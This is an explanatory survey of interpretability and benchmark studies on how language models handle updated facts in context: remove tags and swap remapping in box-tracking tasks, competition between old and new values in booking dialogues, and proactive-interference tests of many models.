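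Raising the new value's score is enough to change the model's answer, even if the old value's score stays the same. Suppose "apple" and "cake" both have a score of 10, and the new sentence raises only "cake", to 12. "Cake" is now about seven times as likely as "apple" (e² ≈ 7.4).

Something must mark the apple as removed, and Tang and colleagues looked for this mark with a probe for each pair of box and object. Each probe predicts whether the object was never in the box, is in it or has left it. The probes could read this "remove tag" at two tokens of the removal sentence, the object and the box number. The tag at the box number would be the better one to use, because by then the sentence has specified both the object and the box. But that tag became harder to read in stories with many changes, while the tag at the object stayed about equally readable.

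To find out which tag the model uses, they erased the directions the probe reads, one layer at a time. Erasing the tag at the object in an early layer brought the removed object back into the answer and left the other contents in place. Erasing the tag at the box number did not bring the object back, and neither did several stronger interventions there. The tag that affects the answer therefore marks the apple as removed without specifying Box 0.

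The apple's return proves little by itself, since erasing the tag in an early layer is fairly close to deleting the removal sentence from the prompt. But the experiment does show where the change takes effect. If the model had written an up-to-date list of contents at the box number and answered from it, interventions there should have changed the answer.

A tag that ignores the box should also cause predictable mistakes, such as leaving out an object that the text removes and later puts back. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which the tag should mislead the model:

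| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object wrongly left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Fixed by erasing the tag, CodeLlama-13B | Fixed by erasing the tag, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes "the hat" from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
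| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The hat texts have the highest failure rates but are the least convincing evidence, because they include an instruction to take a hat from a box that doesn't contain one. A person might well assume that the box number was a mistake. The pill texts contain no such contradiction, and both models still often fail on them.

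The outdated fact in the peach texts is an unusual one, that the peach is gone. Erasing the tag helps CodeLlama-13B in only about a quarter of the cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also get the order of the two operations right, which erasing a tag can't fix. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails on these texts, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a handful of them.

### Swapping two boxes

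A swap tests the two accounts more clearly because it changes two boxes at once and doesn't have to name any object. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a text in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then describes a swap of the items in Box S and Box R and ends with a question about which item Box R contains.

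Oh and Demberg propose that the model leaves the original bindings as they are and applies the swap to the identifiers when it answers. Number the three boxes 0, 1 and 2 in order of mention. Swapping boxes i and j corresponds to a function ρ that exchanges their identifiers:

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box

| Box in the question | Original identifier k | ρ(k) after the swap | Object stored under ρ(k) |
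|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | sock |
| S | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| T | 2 | 2 | toy |

The rabbit keeps identifier 0 throughout. The model gets the right answer for Box R by looking under 1 instead.

If the model instead rewrote the whole state at the swap, the hidden state at the full stop after the swap sentence should contain the new contents of all three boxes. Copying that hidden state from another text should then change the answers about all of them. In Gemma 2 9B, it had only a limited effect, on the box asked about in the question paired with the swap text. Copying the hidden state at the answer position had a stronger effect for every box. That stronger effect is partly guaranteed, because the answer position already holds the answer in the late layers, so the weak effect at the full stop is more informative. The pattern was similar with five boxes and an extra swap as a distraction.

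Oh and Demberg also looked for the attention heads responsible. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal passing from one component to another, and then dropped the heads that contributed little, which left 38 of the model's 672. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still ranked the right object first in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the full model. Randomly chosen sets of 38 heads averaged 34%, which is what guessing among three objects would give.

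However, the average margin by which the right object beat the others fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the small circuit. Some of the current value's lead evidently comes from outside the circuit's 38 heads.

Seventeen of the heads work at the answer position and seem to determine which identifier the model looks for. Oh and Demberg tested them with a second text in which Box S comes first, so that after the swap the right answer for Box R is the first object mentioned. They copied only these heads' attention pattern, with no information about the objects, into the model's run on the original text. The score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control that changed the objects but not the order of the boxes, the score of the other text's object rose by only 0.26.

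The rabbit is the old value for Box R. Redirecting a few attention heads to the first position greatly boosted it, which is hard to reconcile with a model that overwrites the old value and answers from the new one.

Three other models, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, had circuits of similar accuracy relative to the full model, but the details differed. In the Gemma models, changing the identifier in the query vector redirected attention, and making the same change to the key vectors as well cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match the identifiers in the query and key vectors. In the Llama models, the key vectors carried most of the information and the effects didn't cancel.

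### Suppression and remapping

For both removals and swaps, the models leave the original record in place and add something that changes how they use it later, a tag for removals and a redirected pointer for swaps. They do some of this work before the question arrives. The remove tag is already present in the removal sentence, and some information about the swap is present at the end of the swap sentence. But the models don't seem to produce a complete, current account of every box.

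It isn't clear how far this applies to the key in the drawer. In all the box questions, the model is given a container and must say what it holds, but in the key question it is given the object and must say where it is. A "removed" tag on "key" can't make the model choose the safe over the drawer, so some other mechanism must do that.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark may also favour the lazy strategy, because every operation names the objects it moves. The swap task avoids this problem by naming only boxes, but Oh and Demberg tested only a single relevant swap, using only one-token objects.

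Except for Llama-3.1-70B, the models in the removal and swap experiments have 13 billion parameters or fewer. CodeLlama-13B isn't good at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, it gave the full correct contents for only 13% of non-empty boxes that had changed once. Tang and colleagues often selected cases in which at least the first object was right. These cases make the mechanism easier to study but are less representative. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91% on boxes that had changed once. Such examples may also change the mechanism. In CodeLlama-13B, they largely eliminated the tendency of a removal to affect neighbouring boxes more than distant ones.

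Long texts make it harder for a model to combine changes after the question arrives, because it has a limited number of layers in which to do so. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) states that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can't track arbitrary reorderings of five objects over texts of unlimited length. It can track them if it writes out intermediate steps, the number of which grows with the length of the text.

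Practical results in the same work fit this account. Models usually read a single event correctly but had trouble combining many. On five documents with 1,000 room swaps each, three of ten models solved all five by reasoning alone, while five others solved at most one.

A model that writes "the key is now in the safe" in its reasoning is tracking the state of the world in the text. When a later line updates that one, the earlier line remains in the context as another old value, with its own fixed hidden states, until the software removes the reasoning.

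## After an update, do the old and new values both affect the answer?

The box experiments show how a model passes over an old value, but they don't measure how much that value still affects the answer. The most direct test so far, in *Lost with a Map*, uses conversations in which a customer changes a request. Dokme and Heck ran it on eight open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

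### Slots, values and a changed booking

The conversations are based on two public collections. The first, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), contains about 10,000 typed conversations between crowd workers playing a tourist and a clerk. In one sample task, the tourist has to look for a moderately priced restaurant in the centre that serves Australasian food, or British food if there isn't one. Food, price range and area are slots, and their contents are values. When the tourist gives up on Australasian food, the food slot changes from "Australasian" to "British" and the other two slots stay the same. The second collection, Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), spans 45 services and has labels for the slots and values at every turn, according to *SGD-QA* (2021).

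Older booking systems updated an explicit list of slots and values after each message, but a language model has no such list. In the MultiWOZ experiments, it reads the conversation and writes a database query such as "domain: restaurant; food: british; area: centre". The answer position is the last token before the query begins, so the model still has to write the slot's name before its value.

### What probes can read

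Dokme and Heck tested probes on 304 updates in SGD. Each probe chose between the old and new values, so chance accuracy was 50%. At the point where the customer stated the old value, the probes picked it 86.8% to 89.8% of the time, depending on the model. Where the new value was mentioned, they picked the new one 88.5% to 94.1% of the time.

The causal mask prevents the tokens that spell out the old value from attending to the later update, so the figure for the old value shows only that it was readable from those tokens before the update.

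The answer position is more informative, because the model could collect the current value of every slot there. Probes at that position identified which slots were in use well, with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of 0.75 to 0.81. They were much worse at identifying the values. For 3,255 values mentioned three turns earlier, probes were 96% to 99% accurate at the position where the value was mentioned, but only 18% to 31% accurate at the answer position.

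The researchers then added the domain and the slot's name to the end of the text, as though the model had already written "food:", and trained the same kind of probe there. Accuracy rose to between 61.8% and 94.2%. The model apparently retrieves most values only when it is about to write them, though names and times remained hard to read in the smaller Qwen model. This fits the lookback account, in which the answer position first holds a reference and fetches the word later. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) found something similar for a fact that never changes, the name of the user's dog. Blocking the answer's attention to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the text, but only when the block covered the last few layers.

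These results don't establish which of two competing values the model will retrieve. To test this, Dokme and Heck wrote 480 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same two values, but they end with different cues about which one applies. A probe at the answer position picked the valid value in 51.0% to 59.1% of these conversations, and in 47.7% to 57.6% of the SGD updates. Dokme and Heck also tried probes with a hidden layer on four models, and these did no better.

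The models themselves sometimes did much better. Llama 70B preferred the valid value in both members of a pair 72.1% of the time, and Qwen 7B did so 2.7% of the time. Requiring both is a strict test, since a model that always prefers the more recent value gets no pairs right, even if it gets many single conversations right. In the conversations where the probe was wrong, Llama 70B still chose correctly 82% of the time. The probe must therefore have missed information that was already there or that arose later in the computation. It read only one layer, about 70% of the way up, before the model had written the slot's name.

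### Blocking and swapping the mention

Dokme and Heck tested what the mentions contribute, using about 1,190 values that a customer had stated at least three turns earlier and the system hadn't repeated. The models chose the right value 47% to 61% of the time. Blocking attention to the mention from every later position lowered accuracy to between 20% and 24%, while blocking equally long stretches of other text changed it by less than one percentage point. With the mention blocked, the probes for slots gave almost the same output as before. In the restaurant example, the hidden states would still indicate that the customer wants a particular food, but the model would often get the food wrong.

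The researchers also replaced the hidden states at the mention, in an early layer, with those from a conversation that had a different value there. The models then produced the substituted value 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 9% to 12% before the replacement. Inserting the same hidden states at a neighbouring phrase did not reverse the models' preference, nor did inserting random vectors or an unrelated value at the mention. Replacing hidden states this early is close to editing the prompt. The result confirms that the models take the value from its mention, but it doesn't distinguish current values from superseded ones.

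### The same mention with a different status

The key experiment uses 214 matched pairs of conversations. In a typical pair, a customer asks for a cheap restaurant, says which area it should be in, and then asks for an expensive one instead. The system replies that it has made a note. In the first version, the customer's last message confirms the change. In the second, it says to ignore the change and keep the first price range. "Cheap" is in the same place in both versions, but it is superseded in the first and current in the second.

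Dokme and Heck measured how far the model favours "cheap", and how blocking its mention changes that:

z = log P(cheap) − log P(expensive)

Δ = z with "cheap" blocked − z with nothing blocked

A negative Δ means the mention had raised support for "cheap". Averaged over the eight models, Δ was −14.66 when the first value was current and −6.31 when it was superseded. The superseded mention still affected the probabilities, though less than half as much on this scale.

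The scale is logarithmic, so a change of −14.66 divides the odds of "cheap" against "expensive" by about 2.3 million, and a change of −6.31 divides them by about 550. Even a change this large may not affect the answer if "cheap" is the old value and already much less likely than "expensive". When "cheap" is the current value, blocking it can make the model go from strongly preferring the right answer to strongly preferring the wrong one.

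A negative Δ by itself shows little, because blocking the only occurrence of "cheap" lowers the support for it anyway. But if the model had only lost a word to copy, the drop should be about equal in both versions. The drop was larger for the current value in all eight models, while blocking random stretches of text of the same length produced a difference of less than 0.1 between the two versions.

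| Model | Δ when current | Δ when superseded | Extra loss of correct choices when current (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −19.0 | −6.6 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −20.7 | −4.6 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10.5 | −5.2 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −12.9 | −5.3 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | −14.1 | −7.2 | 61 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −9.0 | −6.3 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −19.0 | −11.0 | 5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −12.1 | −4.4 | 70 |

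The last column shows how many more correct choices the model loses when the blocked mention gives a current value than when it gives a superseded one, after subtracting the effect of blocking random text. Choices need a separate measure because they don't always change with Δ. For OLMo 2 7B, the two Δ values differ by about 8, but the choices hardly differ.

The pairs show that a value's status changes how much its mention contributes. The remaining −6.31 may reflect only that the model has a word available to copy. Status may not explain the whole difference between the versions, because with "cheap" blocked, an instruction to keep the first price range has only one price left to refer to, which probably adds to the drop. Dokme and Heck therefore don't claim to have found a separate mechanism that tracks which values are valid.

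### A control for mere exposure

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) uses a different control to address the question that the pairs leave open. In its short texts, a meeting is on Thursday and a correction then moves it to Monday. In the control text, the first sentence puts a dinner on Thursday instead, so "Thursday" still appears once but is not an old value for the meeting.

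When prompted to confirm the day of the meeting, eight of nine models gave "Thursday" higher odds in the corrected text than in the control. The difference was 0.6 to 2.3 on the same logarithmic scale, which means the odds were about 2 to 10 times higher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave "Thursday" lower odds after a correction. So in most of the models, an old value affects the answer more than a word that just happens to be in the text. This effect is far smaller than the drop of 6.31 in the matched pairs, which suggests that much of that drop was due to the missing word, although the two comparisons used different texts and mostly different models.

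Ding also traced how the old value reaches the answer. In six models, blocking attention from the answer position to the first sentence didn't reduce the effect, but blocking attention from all later positions largely removed it. Later tokens, including those in the correction, must therefore have carried the old value to the answer. In the other three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, blocking attention from the answer position alone at least halved the effect, so much of the old value reached the answer directly from the first sentence.

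### Over the next four turns

One might expect the old mention to matter less and less as the conversation moves on. Dokme and Heck blocked the old and new mentions separately at the update and after each of the next four turns, and compared how much each one contributed:

D = support from the new mention − support from the old mention

At the update, D was clearly positive in all eight models, ranging from 8.4 to 19.2. One turn later, it had fallen to between −1.7 and 3.1. After four turns, Llama 70B, Mistral 24B and both Qwen models showed no reliable difference between the two mentions. The other four models depended more on the old mention, with D at −1.1 for OLMo 32B, −1.7 for Llama 8B, −1.8 for Mistral 7B and −3.0 for OLMo 7B.

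This doesn't mean that those four models went back to the old value, because the researchers blocked only the original mentions and left later repetitions visible. Suppose the system confirms a table at a British restaurant. The model can then get "British" from the confirmation, so blocking the customer's words has little effect. Nobody has a reason to repeat "Australasian", so its original mention remains the main source. The steep fall right after the update fits this explanation. The sample also shrank from 727 updates to 334 because many conversations ended sooner, so the figures don't follow the same set of updates throughout.

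The effect of the old mention is easier to interpret. After four turns, it still raised the old value's relative log-probability by 4.7 to 11.6, while random text had almost no effect. Part of that increase again occurs because the model can copy the word.

### Append, select, deploy

Dokme and Heck summarise their account as "append, select, deploy". Values accumulate in the context, and the model has to select the one that applies and then put it in the query. An error can arise at either of the last two steps, or because the model doesn't detect that a slot matters.

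To see which happens in practice, the researchers had models converse with a simulated customer and examined the requirements missing from the models' queries. They called an omission a structure failure if a probe at the answer position didn't find the slot in use. If the probe did find it, they checked which value the model preferred when given the slot's name. They called the omission a binding failure if the model preferred a wrong value and a deployment failure if it didn't. They then added the missing slot's name to the query and let the model fill in the value.

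| Type of omission | Qwen2.5 7B, number | Repaired | Llama 3.1 8B, number | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

The high repair rate for deployment failures is partly a result of the study's design, because the sorting and the repair both supply the slot's name. Still, the model favored the wrong value in few of the omissions.

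Most omissions don't involve old values, so Dokme and Heck looked separately at updates after which a model put the old value in its query. Qwen 7B did this in 29 of 753 updates and Llama 8B in 121 of 884. Blocking the old mention corrected 17 of Qwen's errors (59%) and 47 of Llama's (39%), while blocking random text corrected 10% and 7%. In these cases, the old mention changed the answer itself, not just its probability. When a query was already correct, blocking the old mention almost never made it wrong, but blocking the current mention caused errors in 90% of Qwen's correct queries and 84% of Llama's.

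A model can also correctly identify which instructions the user has withdrawn, such as a request to write in capitals, and still follow them. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the rules in force and the rules withdrawn before each reply. On conversations like those in training, it got this list exactly right 92% of the time. But its replies followed 26% of the withdrawn rules, compared with 11% before training. This figure fell to 4% only after further training on pairs of good and bad replies.

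They also gave the untrained model a correct external list of rules. Replies followed 8% of the withdrawn rules when the list contained only the current ones, and 33% when it also included the withdrawn rules under a heading that said not to follow them.

The models in these experiments are fairly small or no longer recent, but *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that frontier models also do substantially worse when users add to, revise or switch their requests over a conversation.

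### Correcting the query

Finally, Dokme and Heck built a controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database, leaving the language model unchanged. A probe at the answer position estimates the probability that each slot is in use. The controller adds a missing slot if the probability is above 0.70 and proposes deleting one if it is below 0.50. It takes the latest value stated in the customer's messages and cancels a deletion if those messages still support the requirement.

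Across five models, each tested on 1,000 new tasks, the share of queries that were exactly right rose from 31.8% to 62.1%. The share of tasks completed rose less, from 27.2% to 37.1%. Even with queries built from the correct slots and values, the models completed only 42.3% of tasks, so other parts of the conversation account for much of the remaining difficulty.

Little of this improvement comes from replacing outdated values. Of the controller's 21,591 edits, 59% deleted a slot, nearly all the rest added one, and only 355 replaced a value. Deleting entries the database couldn't accept would alone have raised exact queries to 44.5%. In a replay of the omissions, the controller repaired 83% of the deployment failures but only 26 of the 198 binding failures. In 112 of the other binding failures, the customer's messages contained no usable value, and in the remaining 60 the controller inserted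 a wrong one.

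## How often do models answer with an outdated value?

In Dokme and Heck's booking conversations, two small models used the old value in their queries after only a small share of updates. In some texts, the same fact changes far more often. A hospital chart may contain dozens of blood pressure readings for one patient, and only the last one is current. To measure what happens as old values accumulate, researchers have used experiments that psychologists designed to study human memory.

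### Interference in people

Proactive interference occurs when earlier information makes it harder to recall newer information of the same kind. For example, if someone learns the word pair "candle–river" and later learns "candle–trumpet", the first pair can make it harder to recall "trumpet". The second pair can also make it harder to recall "river", which is called retroactive interference.

People can know that a fact has changed and still react to the old one. *Discourse updating* (Richter and Singer, 2017) describes a 1998 study in which O'Brien and colleagues showed this by timing people as they read stories. Readers slow down when Mary orders a cheeseburger if the story has called her a vegetarian. They also slow down, though less, if the story has explained that she is no longer one. Some versions even reveal that the earlier claim was a joke or a lie. Zwaan and Madden disputed the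 finding in 2004 with their own experiments. O'Brien's group replied that some of the key words came at the ends of sentences, where readers pause anyway, and found the slowdown again with texts that avoided this.

Frick, Kendeou and Schüler (2024), in *Knowledge revision processes during reading*, point out that slower reading doesn't mean people have failed to update, since many still answer questions about the current state correctly. Schüler, Blinova and Frick (2026), in *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?*, used texts like one in which Terry plans to buy an oboe but buys a cello instead. Readers responded faster to statements about the outdated fact just after a sentence about the new one than just before it, which suggests that the sentence had brought the old fact back to mind. Adding pictures of the new fact made no difference.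 So, as with the models in the booking experiments, an old fact can affect how people process a text even when they know the current one.

### A stream of updates

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted the word-pair experiment for language models. A model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". In the main experiment, each of 46 categories receives between 3 and 400 values in turn, with the categories interleaved. The model must then give the latest value for every category.

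Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(number of values per category)

Each doubling of the number of values therefore lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but all except one had fallen to zero by 400 values. The largest models declined more slowly. When the entries came in strict sequence instead of random order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a number of values that differed between models, then collapsed.

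More values also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the text fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% with two categories and less than 5% with all 46, so length isn't the only difficulty. But the number of old values was also fixed, and only the number of answers required at once changed, so the scores for 46 categories are weak evidence of how a model would do on a single question. *When Context Changes* controls for length better by including equally long texts in which nothing was updated, and its models had almost no trouble with them.

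Telling the models to ignore old values barely helped. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" into the stream, and accuracy at 100 values per category rose by less than 10 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell. Asking the models to first work out where the answer would be didn't help either, although they correctly located it at the end of the stream.

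The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user announces a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it normally did at 30 to 45. However, the method also leads the model to disregard everything before the exchange, including facts that are still current.

### First value or last value?

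Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams to compare the two kinds of interference. Each of 46 categories again received N values, with N between 3 and 300. The model read the same stream whether it had to report the first value in each category or the last. Errors on first values would indicate retroactive interference, and errors on last values proactive interference.

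Average accuracy on first values was 94% at N = 3, was still 96% at N = 50, and fell to 25% at N = 300. On last values it fell from 94% to 3%. To summarise each model's results in one number, Chattaraj and Raj calculated the area under its accuracy curve:

score = ∫ accuracy(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

A perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models with complete results scored higher on first values than on last ones, by 69.5 points on average. This average gap was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gap across models (Cohen's d), and by the usual convention anything above 0.8 is a large effect.

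| Model | Score on first values | Score on last values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 156.1 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

The direction of the gap is consistent, but the individual scores deserve little weight. It would be surprising if GPT-3.5 Turbo followed updates better than GPT-5. Two reasoning models, o1 and o4-mini, both scored 22.0. With straight lines between the tested values of N, the formula gives exactly this score to a model that is perfect at N = 3 and scores zero from N = 10 onwards. Such a sudden drop may have more to do with missing or badly formatted answers than with old values. Text length is also a problem, because the stream contains 13,800 entries at N = 300, too many to fit in the study's smallest context windows, of about 8,000 tokens.

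Some wrong answers don't contain an outdated value, so low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of old-value errors. Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 wrong answers about last values, including some from 15 further models with incomplete results. In 56.1% of them, the model gave an earlier value from the right category, and in 42.5% it gave no value. Values from other categories and invented values together made up less than 1%.

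The two studies' findings conflict on whether larger models perform better. Wang and Sun found that size predicted resistance to proactive interference among open models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicted accuracy on first values but not on last ones. Their sample includes many proprietary models whose sizes are estimates, which could hide a relationship between size and accuracy on last values.

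### Are people really the opposite?

In comparable word-pair experiments, new pairs usually disrupt people's memory of old ones more than the reverse, so Chattaraj and Raj describe the models' pattern as the inverse of the human one. But they didn't test people themselves. The comparison is also as uneven as the earlier one with timed readers of stories, because people in memory experiments can't look back at the pairs.

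Wang and Sun found that the models' accuracy kept falling as old associations accumulated. They cite research in which people's accuracy levels off instead, apparently because people detach outdated associations before storing new ones.

First values may be easier for a transformer to retrieve because of the causal mask. When a model reads the first entry for "visual art", it can detect that no earlier entry has that category, so it could mark the entry as the first right away. The mask hides later entries, so the model has to work out which entry is the last when the question arrives. Chattaraj and Raj suggest instead that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them, but they did not test this explanation.

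### The gap in lists of real facts

Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up lists that pair one random word with 32 to 512 others in turn, and asked for the earliest and latest of these values together (*Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*). Accuracy on the earliest value stayed high in all 13 models, while accuracy on the latest fell as the lists grew. The gap widened quickly between 32 and 128 values and levelled off from 256 in many models, though in the weakest it had little room to grow further. In one set of results, Llama 3.1 8B gave the earliest value correctly 98.3% of the time and the latest 4.5%. Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash had much smaller gaps.

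The gap in accuracy between the earliest and latest values also appeared in 164 lists of real facts, such as the successive presidents of Italy. These lists contained fewer than nine values on average. Llama 3.1 8B was right about the earliest value 96.3% of the time and the latest 75.6%, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 99.4% and 88.4%. Rewriting the lists as prose changed the scores but didn't remove the gap. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, so the real lists are a less reliable test of reading than the made-up ones.

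Changing the prompt helped a little here too. Showing Llama 3.1 8B two worked examples, or telling it to treat the values as a chain in which each replaces the one before, raised its accuracy on the latest real value to 84.8%. Telling it to treat earlier values as obsolete raised it only to 76.8%.

### The same model can look good or bad

The rate of old-value errors varies between tests, even for the same model and number of updates. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, gave Qwen2.5 7B texts in which one attribute of a person, such as their mood or occupation, changes repeatedly. With up to 32 values, the model named the latest one at least 96% of the time. On 100 randomly sampled lists from Qiao and colleagues, also with 32 values, the same model was right 36 times.

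Several differences between the tests could explain this. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati used values that suit the attribute and asked for one word, while Qiao and colleagues used unrelated words and asked for two values in a fixed format. Neither study shows which difference matters most.

Compressing a model's weights can also affect its accuracy. Many users do this to save memory, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. With 64 values, compression lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81.0% to 68.3%. Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini also got worse at following changing words. Across the trials with words, the share of answers that gave an old value rose from 21.5% to 24.6%. Compression did not make models worse at following changing numbers, such as a temperature or stock price.

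### Which old value comes back?

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether models return to the first value or to the one just before the current value. Chattaraj and Raj report that wrong answers came mostly from early in the stream when there were three values (N = 3), but the only old values then are the first and the second. As N grew, the average position of the wrong answers moved towards the middle, which could mean that models picked old values from throughout the stream or mixed very early ones with very late ones.

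Wang and Sun's results suggest that the number of updates explains much of the disagreement. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the current one. With more updates, they also included much earlier values. With the most updates, many answers had never appeared in the stream, though a substantial share of the errors still came from its very beginning.

The number of updates can't fully explain which old value a model gives, because models also differ on identical lists. In Qiao and colleagues' test with 32 values, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers tended to come from near the beginning of the list, while Qwen2.5 7B's clustered near the end. In *When Context Changes*, wrong answers tended to be the most recent old value, even when larger models were given 64 old values.

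Repetition strongly affects which old value a model gives by mistake. When a conversation in that study mentioned an old value again, that value accounted for at least 94.5% of the errors in which a model answered with an old value. The repeated value was always the most recent old one, but without the repetition, the most recent old value accounted for only 44% to 61% of these errors in Llama 3.1 8B.

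Wording matters too. After Wang and Sun's instruction to "forget all the previous updates", errors clustered on the values just before the instruction, while categories in the same stream without the instruction showed no such cluster. The instruction made those values more likely as answers, when it was supposed to make them less likely. The number of updates, repetition, wording and the choice of model all affect which old value a model gives, so it would be wrong to say that models generally prefer the first or the latest one.

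### Newer models

Most of these percentages describe models from 2024 and 2025. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, using models such as DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. They found that models trained to reason before answering generally did no better than their ordinary counterparts. *PI-LLM Bench*, the dataset page for their test, later added GPT-5 and Grok 4 to its list of failing models. The most recent models in Chattaraj and Raj's comparison include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and Claude 4.5 Opus did almost as well on last values as on first ones.

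Results from September 2026 suggest that simple lists have become much easier for the best models. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts with 256 old values for one variable, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about logs of 2,048 operations, in which each change depends on earlier ones. With those logs, a model has to work out the current value as well as find it, so the failures don't show how often the models answered with an old value.

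## Why does an old value win when the new one is still readable?

When a model wrongly answers "drawer", it may have lost the information that the key is in the safe, or it may still have it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues tried to find out which. They traced old-value errors from the answers down to single attention heads, then tried to correct them without retraining the model.

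Their simplest test gives a variable several values in turn, with unrelated lines in between, and asks Qwen2.5-7B for the latest one. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable and two were other values from the text. The model was nearly perfect on equally long texts that assigned the variable only once.

Length still matters once a text contains old values. With two old values, accuracy fell from 91% in texts of 20 lines to 70% in texts of 80 lines. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern for retrieval in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four of the five kept at least 97% accuracy up to about 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. Accuracy fell when the filler had the same format as the statement the model had to find.

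### When an old value is only a slip

The same researchers' hardest test uses logs that track 16 slots holding parcels or software builds. Each operation rotates the contents of two, three or four slots, unless it is marked as aborted or as a test. After 2,048 operations, the model has to identify the contents of one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right when the prompt simply listed the final contents.

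Nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit without an answer, and the other 13 wrong answers all named an earlier occupant of the slot. Almost any wrong answer would look like an old-value error here, because each of the 16 items has probably been in every slot. In one published example, the item in question moved 210 times in about 1,500 operations, and at that rate a slot's contents change hundreds of times over a whole log. Opus traced that item backwards correctly through all 210 moves and then misread a single rotation, which is a kind of mistake that competition between old and new values doesn't explain.

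*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) describes a similar gap in Jev, a model that makes decisions in one pass. Jev found every single update it was asked about, but its accuracy was between 53% and 80% when the answer depended on 16 updates together. Of 145 wrong answers about a user's current state, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user, usually because Jev had left out the later updates.

In a further test by Guo and colleagues, four reasoning models made bookings and schedules under changing requirements. When given the full history, each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. The other attempts were cut off, failed or had an invalid format, and none showed a model clearly acting on outdated requirements. The experiments on what happens inside a model therefore concern an error that the researchers could study mainly in smaller, open models.

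### Reading the current value from a wrong answer

The researchers wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user changes a preference for a music genre, a meal style or a learning style. Each preference has seven possible values, and the preference in the question has between one and six old values. A linear probe predicted one of the 21 values from the last layer's hidden state at the answer position. The researchers tested the probe only on conversations outside its training data.

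When the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value a mean probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% with shuffled labels. Adjusted for text length, the scores were about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the current value was only slightly harder to read.

Shuffled labels are a weak control. A stricter baseline is a probe that detects only which values of the right preference have appeared and guesses among them. It would pick the current value about 29% of the time. If it had also learned that a value repeated near the end is always an old one, it could reach about 45% in conversations with such a repetition. The hidden states must therefore distinguish the current value from the others in some other way.

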